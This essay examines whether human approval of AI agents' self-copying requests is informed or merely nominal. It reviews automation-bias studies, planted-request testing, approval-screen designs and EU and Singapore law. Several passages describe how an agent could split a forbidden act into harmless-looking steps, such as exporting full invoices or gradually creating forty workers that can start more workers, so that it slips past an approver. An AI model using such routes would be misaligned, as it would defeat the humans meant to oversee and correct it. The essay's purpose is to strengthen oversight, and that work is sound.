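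But a 39% rejection rate shows only that users read plans closely enough to disagree with them, not that they would notice danger in them. Someone may reject a plan because she prefers another programming library. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* takes the figure as a sign that people excel at judging the general direction of the work. The figure can't support that conclusion, because Anthropic reported no test with a dangerous step hidden in a plan. Long plans may also bring back the inattention they were meant to prevent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

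A company that relied on rare requests could at least check whether reviewers still paid attention to them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the agent's operations become more complex. The company would also have to count copies honestly, since the easiest way to keep requests rare is to stop classifying most copies as copies. A low number of requests is therefore reassuring only if someone outside the company has checked for copies that never went to review.

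## Do people judge independently of what the machine recommends?

Suppose the engineer gets only one copying request a week, on Monday morning, in a window that looks different from everything else on her screen. She reads every word. The agent writes that the job needs forty copies and that they are safe to start, and she approves the request without checking either claim. Automation bias can explain her approval, since it affects even rested people on their first request, but approval fatigue can't, since she has answered no other requests that day.

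In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed science and logic questions with a language model that argued for a set answer. The instructions warned them that the model might be wrong. In the first conversation, students who had confidently chosen the true answer changed their minds 57% of the time when the model argued for a false one.

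### Errors of omission and commission

A person makes an *error of omission* when she misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The engineer would make this error if she overlooked the workers' ability to start more workers because the request didn't mention it. A person makes an *error of commission* when she follows wrong advice from the machine. The engineer would make this error if she approved the copies because the agent called them safe, even though she could see in the network settings that they could reach the internet.

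In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) produced both errors in an experiment with a simulated flight task. Some students had only the instruments, while others also had a computer aid that watched the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Students with the aid also followed recommendations that contradicted both their training and the instruments, which were always right. Automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information, according to a passage from the study quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine.

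Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They explained the bias largely by where people direct their attention, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes. Their review suggests that a company can't solve the problem just by choosing senior approvers and telling them to be careful. These measures may still reduce the bias, though, and newer experiments suggest that expertise sometimes does.

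### What experience protects

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate on a standard scale how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results.

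| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal when the machine's suggestion was wrong, although even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong. When the suggestion was right, the groups' accuracy was within three percentage points of each other. If approvers of AI requests behave similarly, a company could not tell its best approvers from its worst by how they handle ordinary, harmless requests.

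The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. Also, a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long.

Radiologists make errors of omission too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which an AI wrongly marked cancer cases as clear. The median reader's detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% to 39%, and readers spent less time looking at them. A request with no warnings could similarly draw the engineer's attention away from the settings that matter.

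### Doctors with training in AI

Those radiologists saw only a rating, but a language model can also explain its advice fluently. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including on how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

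The doctors offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. The advice contained errors in three of their six cases, so the loss on those cases was about 28 points if the other three were unaffected. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

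The trial is small and compares bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. But it does show that bad advice could still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. A warning about the particular case may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, those who saw an accuracy rating beside each piece of advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

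### Programmers who check the wrong thing

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the engineer's situation. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. For instance, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions said in advance that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

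Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there were results. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got.

| How far the review got | Number of defects |
|---|---|
| No checking beyond the automatic checks | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A check of a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
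| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In nearly every case, the participant did something beyond the required check and so would have looked like an active reviewer in a log. Most failures came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. The engineer could easily make the same mistake by running one worker, seeing that it processes data correctly, and approving forty without having learned whether a worker can start another worker.

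Participants were also usually confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. A rule requiring approvers to say whether they were sure would therefore catch few of these mistakes.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so an engineer who uses agents every day isn't necessarily better at checking the agents' work.

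Seeing their mistakes seemed to help participants fix hidden defects. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them which of their solutions had failed, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of that rise. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a successful task came between the failure and the current task. The second figure comes from just six people, so it only hints that a single success can restore a person's trust.

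Some of the defects were hard to find. Because no group in this study reviewed the same code from a human colleague, the results can't separate the effect of that difficulty from the effect of trust in the agent. Similarly, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people who checked an agent's work on a computer from a log of its steps missed small errors with large effects.

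### People who resist the machine

Other studies have found much less deference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four involved experts on tasks from their own field, while several of the nine relied on paid online workers with no stake in the answer. On this evidence, an engineer who knows her system should defer less than the average participant.

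In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then reconsidered with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they changed a right answer to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong answer 29 times. Wrong advice misled them at a higher rate than 7%, since the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. Still, these experts mostly kept to their own judgment.

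*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy followed incorrect AI advice less often than the general public (3.9% versus 9.0%), but were not correspondingly more willing to follow correct advice. Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared notes from real consultations by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, and found no sign that the doctors who had it copied its assessments. This is reassuring about routine use, but the trial didn't test how doctors respond to planted errors.

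People can also trust machines too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this *algorithm aversion*. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't. This held even for those who had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

Aversion would give the approver some protection, but only if she finds out about the agent's mistakes. An engineer may never learn that a copy she approved last month kept running after its job ended. Aversion also isn't independent judgment, because an engineer who refuses every request for a month after one bad sub-agent is still reacting to the machine's reputation rather than judging each request.

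Automation bias varies a great deal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it depends on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. It cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Refusing to let an AI copy itself takes one click, but explaining the resulting delay to a manager takes more effort.

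### When deferring is reasonable

Much of what these studies count as bias could be sensible behaviour by someone who expects the machine to be right. Suppose the agent recommends approving every copying request, one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the engineer's own check is wrong 2% of the time. She would judge about 21 of every 1,000 requests dangerous, and about 20 of those would be harmless. So when she disagrees with the agent, the agent is right about 95% of the time. If she approved everything without checking, she would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 98% if she followed her own check.

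By that measure she should always defer, but then she would stop no dangerous copies. If she refuses whenever her check raises an alarm, she stops nearly every dangerous copy but makes about 20 needless refusals for each one she stops. Those refusals are well worth making if the dangerous copy could escape everyone's control, but not if it could only crash a test server.

She can also defer to the agent on some points without giving up her judgment. If the agent estimates that the job will take four hours, she can accept the figure and still decide for herself whether forty copies are acceptable. Her approval no longer works as a check when she relies on the agent for the decision that the clause assigns to her, because she would have approved a dangerous version of the request just as readily.

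Deferring to the machine matters most when a wrong approval can't be undone and no one else will check it, and is least excusable when checking is easy. Research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites found that explanations reduce over-reliance on an AI when verifying its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The engineer can look up whether a worker can start another worker, so she has little reason to take the agent's word for it. For forecasts, which she can't look up, she might reasonably rely on test results, preferably from a source other than the requesting system.

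### A record earned on other requests

Automation bias research usually studies machines that give advice about something other than themselves, such as a mammogram. An agent that asks to copy itself is recommending its own request, even if it doesn't try to influence the engineer. Asking for forty copies implies a recommendation to approve them, because the agent would not have asked if its plan didn't call for them.

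The agent's past success makes the recommendation more persuasive. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave 420 students five questions each. On the first four, the AI assistant was either always right or always wrong. On the last, it recommended a wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Some students could discuss the questions with the assistant, while others saw only its answer in a one-line hint.

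| What students saw | Accepted the wrong answer after four right ones | Accepted it after four wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers revealed after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no answers revealed | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, correct answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no answers revealed | 19% | 16% |

The one-line hints test deference more cleanly than the conversations do, because the hints contained no argument. Even so, after four correct hints, a quarter of the students gave up an answer they had been almost certain of. Two-thirds did so after conversing with the model, though the researchers had told it to persuade them.

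When Jones and colleagues did not reveal the correct answers, students were about as likely to follow an assistant that had been wrong four times as one that had been right four times; the difference was not significant. An engineer who approves copies but never hears what they did is in much the same position. She may remember a long run of good requests when she knows only that nobody complained.

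Suppose, though, that the record is real. If an agent has made 300 requests of one kind and none caused harm, the engineer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such requests are harmful, provided the next request resembles the earlier ones. Three hundred harmless file edits are good evidence that the agent edits files safely, but very little evidence about its first request to copy itself, which depends on other abilities and could fail in ways that a file edit can't. A record of 300 harmless sub-agents on the company's own servers would be more relevant, but still weak evidence about a copy on someone else's machine.

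People reasonably trust a good colleague with new work, and a supporter of deference could argue that the AI's record shows general competence and earns it the same trust. But a manager can usually correct a colleague's first mistake. The engineer can do that with a worker that stops at six o'clock, though not with a copy that leaves the company's control.

### Losing the skill to check

An engineer who wants to judge for herself also needs the skill to do so, and she can lose that skill through lack of practice as machines do more of the work. Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, her 1983 paper on industrial control rooms. The loss can grow from one generation of operators to the next. She pointed out that the first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it by hand and still relied on what they had learned then, but their successors would not have that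 experience.

She also noted that, even with practice, a person checking a machine that makes better decisions than people do can judge only whether each decision looks acceptable, not whether it is right. Likewise, an engineer reviewing an agent's plan to make forty copies of itself may find the plan plausible but be unable to tell whether ten copies, or none, would be better.

Evidence that AI agents erode skill is still preliminary, but some users notice the loss. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with an AI's help may never develop the knowledge needed to oversee it. They add that experts also rely too much on AI just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer works in an unfamiliar programming language. A worker pool whose workers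 can multiply is also just outside most engineers' field.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise while the work is under way. People must also discover mistakes to adapt, and the students who never saw the correct answers didn't adapt at all.

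The loss of skill could matter a great deal. In the Python experiment, advanced programmers caught more than three times as many hidden defects as beginners. If years of delegation moved an advanced engineer even part of the way towards a beginner's level, she would miss more dangerous requests, while her job title and confidence stayed the same.

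## How an informed approval could be told from a nominal one

An engineer who has lost the skill to check an agent's work leaves the same log entry as one who still has it, so an inspector needs other evidence to tell their approvals apart. Some of it could come from the procedure: what the request disclosed, who wrote it and how long the engineer had to consider it. An inspector could also test the engineer's understanding with questions she must answer before her approval takes effect, or test her performance by planting requests she should refuse and counting how many she refuses.

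### What each test can catch

The procedure is the easiest to check because the evidence is a set of records, like those a court uses to decide whether company directors informed themselves. But the records have to concern the act that the software actually carries out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software then runs. Blycha and colleagues propose an architecture in which an approval covers one fixed description of an act, and the gate carries out only that act.

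A test of understanding would require the engineer to answer a few questions before her approval took effect, such as whether a worker can start another worker, what the workers can reach, and who can stop them. Software could check her answers against the pool's actual settings, so nobody would have to interview her months later. She could guess the answer to one yes-or-no question half the time, but she would guess four in a row correctly only once in 16 attempts on average.

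*Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research* (Flory and Emanuel, 2004) reviewed five trials of a similar method in medical research, in which researchers quizzed volunteers about a study and corrected their mistakes. Scores rose in all five, but the volunteers may only have memorised the answers. An engineer who sees the same four questions every week will also memorise the answers, so the questions have to vary. The agent must also be unable to supply the answers.

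Asking the engineer whether she feels in control is not enough to tell whether her approval was informed. In Yan's experiment, the people who wrote standing rules let through the most overreach but reported about as much control as everyone else.

The table shows how four approvers of the forty workers might do.

| Approver | Procedure | Understanding | Planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes "worker" in its usual sense and clicks in two seconds | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |
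| Designed the pool and clicks in two seconds | Fails | Passes | Probably passes |
| Reads her email until a two-minute timer runs out, then clicks | Passes | Fails | Probably fails |
| Knows all the answers but never refuses anything | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Any rule based only on procedure would reject the second approver's approval, even though it was informed. A short quiz would let her show what she knows in under a minute. But the fourth approver could pass the quiz and still give a nominal approval, since she may understand the risk and approve anyway because her manager wants the job done by Friday.

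### What a yes proves

Without any of these tests, an outsider learns very little from an approval about whether the copy is safe. Suppose that 1% of copying requests are dangerous, and that approvers accept 97% of the harmless ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. Of 10,000 requests, they would approve 9,603 of the 9,900 harmless ones and about 86 of the 100 dangerous ones. The chance that a request is dangerous would therefore fall only from 1% before review to about 0.9% (86 in 9,689) after approval.

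These figures are an illustration, not an estimate. The 86.4% is the share of planted commands that testers approved in Anthropic's study, and the 97% is the approval rate for all permission prompts in everyday use, not only harmless ones. Nobody knows what share of copying requests are dangerous.

The main result depends on how far apart the approval rates for dangerous and harmless requests are, so changing the 1% would not change it. An approver who said yes to everything would leave the risk that an approved request is dangerous at 1%. One who refused 89% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's automated check did, and approved 97% of harmless ones would cut that risk to about 0.1%.

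A refusal is more informative than an approval. On the same figures, approvers refuse about 311 requests, of which 14 (4.4%) are dangerous. A company that lets an agent reword a refused request and ask again therefore wastes the best evidence its approvers produce. If the two answers were independent, a dangerous request that could be submitted twice would be approved 98% of the time.

None of this shows that any particular approval was nominal, since some of the people who approved may have understood the request perfectly.

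### A second approver

A company could require two reviewers to approve each copy. If each refused 13.6% of dangerous requests and their mistakes were independent, together they would refuse about 25% (1 − 0.864²). To reach 89%, the company would need sixteen reviewers, all of whom would have to approve. If each of them also refused 3% of harmless requests, together they would block 39% of the harmless requests.

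This calculation is also only an illustration, because real reviewers don't make independent mistakes. They read the same description, work to the same deadline and often have the same habits. Some dangerous requests also look harmless to nearly everyone, and Anthropic's testers and its automated check tended to miss the same commands. If all sixteen reviewers caught the same 13.6% of requests and missed the rest, they would do no better than one.

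For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines to children in hospital. Where the rules required two nurses to check a dose, two nearly always did, but the first usually told the second what to expect. Checks of this kind did not reduce errors compared with a check by one nurse.

The engineer's company could easily repeat this mistake, because a colleague who sees "approved" beside the engineer's name is likely to agree. He should get the request without her verdict, preferably with a description from another source. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person overseeing an agent not benefit when its output is approved. That would rule out the engineer if she is waiting for the job to finish.

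A second approver at least doubles the staff time, so it makes more sense for unusual requests than for all of them. Blycha and colleagues would add a second approver when an agent floods the first approver with requests. For some kinds of action, they would also split the required credential into shares held by separately run systems, so that one approval could never be enough.

### Planted requests

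Airports have used planted tests for decades. Their software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the software then shows whether it was a test.

These tests may improve performance as well as measure it, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Planting threats makes them less rare, and an engineer who finds something to refuse every week may likewise read the other requests more closely.

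Passing these tests doesn't guarantee good security, however. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons and explosives past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although the airports already tested screeners with planted X-ray images. The attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including body searches, not just how well screeners read X-rays. Still, a company could make a similar mistake if it planted badly worded prompts and never tested whether an agent could persuade an approver to agree.

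Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output and, when a reviewer misses one, considering a break, a change of duties or retraining. A company could test an engineer in the same way by planting copying requests that she should refuse, but her approval of one must never trigger any real action. The company should also count how many harmless requests she refuses, because someone who refuses everything will pass every planted test.

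Running enough tests is harder. If the company planted one request a month and the engineer refused all twelve in a year, her true catch rate could still be as low as 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take 29 refusals in a row to show that she catches more than 90%, and 299 to show that she catches more than 99%. An approver who gets five real requests a week could handle one planted request a week without much trouble, which would produce 29 results in about seven months, but the company may have changed the model by then.

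Pooling the results of ten approvers would be quicker and might satisfy a regulator, but it would measure the quality of the group. It would not show whether the engineer's approval of the forty workers was informed.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that companies could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. They also warn that a measure can lose its value once people aim at it. For instance, if an agent's real requests always name a project and the planted ones don't, engineers might learn to tell them apart and be careful only when they suspect a test.

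### Making approvers think first

Planted requests can expose an inattentive approver, but a company would rather prevent inattention. One way is to make people think before they see the AI's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI offered suggestions, about a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others saw it only after choosing an ingredient themselves, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking to request it.

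The table shows what happened when the AI had picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

| | Saw the suggestion at once | Had to choose, wait or click first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's mistake | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The delays and extra steps helped, but people still did much worse than those who saw no suggestion. The three methods didn't differ reliably. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, they made no difference to accuracy.

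People also tended to do best on cases the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that lets its engineers choose their own approval screen will probably end up with a bad one. The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy hard thinking.

For copying, the most useful check may be to ask the engineer, before she sees the agent's number, how many copies the job needs. If she writes "ten" and the agent requests forty, she has a reason to ask why. Her answer also gives an inspector a record of what she thought before the agent influenced her. A 30-second delay alone leaves no such record, and she could spend it on something else.

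In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI's plan and draft, some of which contained deliberate errors. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none. According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most.

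However, the only statistically significant difference in overreliance was between the first two groups, and neither differed reliably from the group that had no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for the tasks and participants' traits, people who answered questions about assumptions were less likely to judge the AI's work correctly than people who had no questions. The study therefore gives a developer little reason to think that adding a question to a plan will produce better approvals.

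### Whole plans and fewer requests

That result also bears on the idea of putting the copying decision into the plan for the whole job, which is attractive because users reject plans far more often than single requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that when developers stepped in, it was mostly to correct a misunderstood task, not to stop a risky action. Many plan rejections may have the same purpose. An engineer might send back a plan because it cleans the wrong table and never notice the line about forty copies.

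In the same survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. So an inspector can't assume that an engineer known for careful code reviews is equally careful with permission prompts. Her record on plans wouldn't show how careful she is either. To find out, the company would have to plant a dangerous copying step in a few plans and see who objected.

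A cap on requests could protect approvers from fatigue, but fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions in Yan's experiment. Standing rules also saved people little or no time, counting the time spent writing them (129 seconds on average, compared with 142 for people who approved every action).

A cap on requests gives agents and developers a reason to ask for more copies at once. If the engineer will answer only five requests a week, an agent that needs forty workers on Monday and perhaps forty more on Thursday may ask for four hundred on Monday to be safe. The number of copies each approval can cover therefore needs a cap too, or each of her decisions will carry more risk.

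### A briefing that the agent didn't write

The engineer would depend less on the agent's account if someone else prepared the information. Hossain and colleagues tested this with a monitor that records what an agent does and ignores the agent's description of it. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a person who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

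An agent could multiply in the same way. On Tuesday, the engineer lets it edit the script that starts each worker. On Wednesday, she gives the workers a password for the company's hosting service. On Thursday, the agent asks to increase the number of workers to forty. No single request looks dangerous, but approving all three produces forty agents that can start more agents.

Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen and gave each person 12 decisions.

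| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
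| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, because people both understood more and refused more of what they should have refused. At these rates, and still assuming that 1% of requests are dangerous, a yes on the last screen would lower the chance that a request is dangerous from 1% to about 0.3%, compared with about 0.6% for a yes on the first screen.

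Most of the gain came from giving people the facts at all. The difference between the log and the last screen was uncertain, with an interval from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the danger depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the two screens. A one-line statement of the effect might not be enough for such requests, so the screen would need to explain each step from Tuesday's script to Thursday's request.

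Half the requests were unsafe, far more than any company would see, so a real approver would probably be less alert. The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media. In separate tests without people, the monitor detected 89.2% of violations, but when it could see only part of what the agent did, it caught just 63.8% of those that built up over several steps. An engineer who trusts the monitor's briefing will have no warning of the violations it misses. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent, and that nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice such an error.

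### What existing law requires

European law already distinguishes recorded consent from valid consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and requires companies that rely on consent to be able to demonstrate it.

The leading case concerns Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery in Germany in 2013. Its entry page had a pre-ticked box for agreeing to let advertisers track users with cookies. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that leaving the box ticked was not consent. A user might not have read the text beside the box, or even noticed the box, so no one could establish objectively that the user had agreed. The court added that users must be told how long the cookies will operate and whether third parties can access them.

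The engineer's click would pass the first part of this test, because she did something active. It would fail the part about information, because "scale worker pool to 40" didn't include how long the workers would run or what they could reach. In a 2020 case about the telephone company Orange Romania, the same court held that a signed contract with a clause that the customer had been informed and had consented did not prove it when the company's staff had ticked the box. A log entry of "approver informed of risks" deserves the same scepticism when an agent or its developer fills it in.

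As with surgery, though, GDPR consent protects a person's control over something of her own. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions are closer to an approval clause, because they concern a human who reviews a machine's decision about somebody else. In guidance revised in 2018, European data protection regulators said that a company can't avoid these rules through human involvement that is "just a token gesture". The rules still cover a decision if the reviewer routinely adopts the machine's output without any real influence on the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

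An inspector could check whether a reviewer approves requests routinely by looking for decisions the reviewer changed, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because an engineer who approves 300 requests in a row may have been right each time. Planting requests that should be refused would distinguish her from someone who never reads them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control where lawmakers consider the two-person rule disproportionate.

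"Separately" is the important word, given what happened with the nurses. The rest of Article 14 mostly concerns what an overseer must be *able* to do, so a provider could comply by building an excellent screen even if the engineer never read it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Self-copying isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so an agent that only runs data jobs would normally fall outside Article 14.

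Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, fits the engineer's case better because it is about agents. It advises organisations to decide which actions need human approval, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones, and to keep approval requests short and clear. It also recommends training the people who approve and regularly auditing whether their oversight works. Such an audit checks more than whether people followed the procedure, and a company could carry it out with planted requests. But the framework is voluntary, and it doesn't specify what happens to an approval that fails the audit.

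### When an approval fails the test

Suppose the engineer's approval was only nominal. The request never mentioned copies, she approved it in two seconds, and she tells an inspector that she thought a worker was an ordinary process. The law could treat her approval as void, presume it valid until someone proves otherwise, or let it stand and punish the company for how it obtained her approval.

If the approval is void, the company has been running forty unapproved copies since she clicked. It has broken the ban and must stop the copies and anything they have started. This gives developers the strongest reason to write honest requests. The law would have to let only regulators and injured people argue that an approval is void, so that a company couldn't disown approvals that turned out badly.

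Voiding a nominal approval works best before the copies start. Software could refuse to launch a copy until the request was labeled as self-copying and the engineer had answered questions about it. Once a copy is running on a stranger's server, voiding the approval does not stop it. The rule is also harsh if the test is vague, because a company may learn only months later that it had been breaking the law. The designer of the worker pool, who understood the request but approved it as quickly as an engineer who did not, would have to show what she knew or have a valid approval voided.

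With a presumption of validity, the log counts as proof, and the workers keep running, until the inspector produces evidence against it. Here the inspector has plenty of evidence in the wording, the two seconds and the engineer's own account, though the company might answer that everyone on her team knew what a worker was. In most cases the inspector would have less, since the company holds the records and the engineer has every reason to say she understood.

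The law could reduce this imbalance by shifting the burden of proof when an approval looks suspicious. A 60-word request takes about 15 seconds to read, so if the engineer approved it after two seconds, the company could have to show that the engineer already knew what was in it. The GDPR puts the burden on the company from the start. That seems the better rule for a copy that can leave the developer's machines, because any delay in settling a dispute may be too long.

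Under the third approach, the forty workers stay lawful, and the regulator fines the company for sending a request that hid what they were. Customers who depend on the job keep their service, and no one has to decide what the engineer was thinking. The AI Act works broadly like this. It sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of its oversight duties.

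A fine is a reasonable response to forty worker copies that stop at six o'clock. But a developer racing its competitors may treat the fine as a cost of moving quickly, and an approval that still stands doesn't oblige the company to shut the copies down. If a copy is on an outside machine, the regulator would be punishing the bad approval process but leaving the copy in place.

The company should handle failures on planted requests separately, because they show how reliable an approver is, not whether a particular approval was informed. If the engineer wrongly approves three of four planted requests, her approval of the forty workers might still have been informed. But the company should stop sending her copying requests until she has retrained, and have someone else review the copies she approved that are still running.
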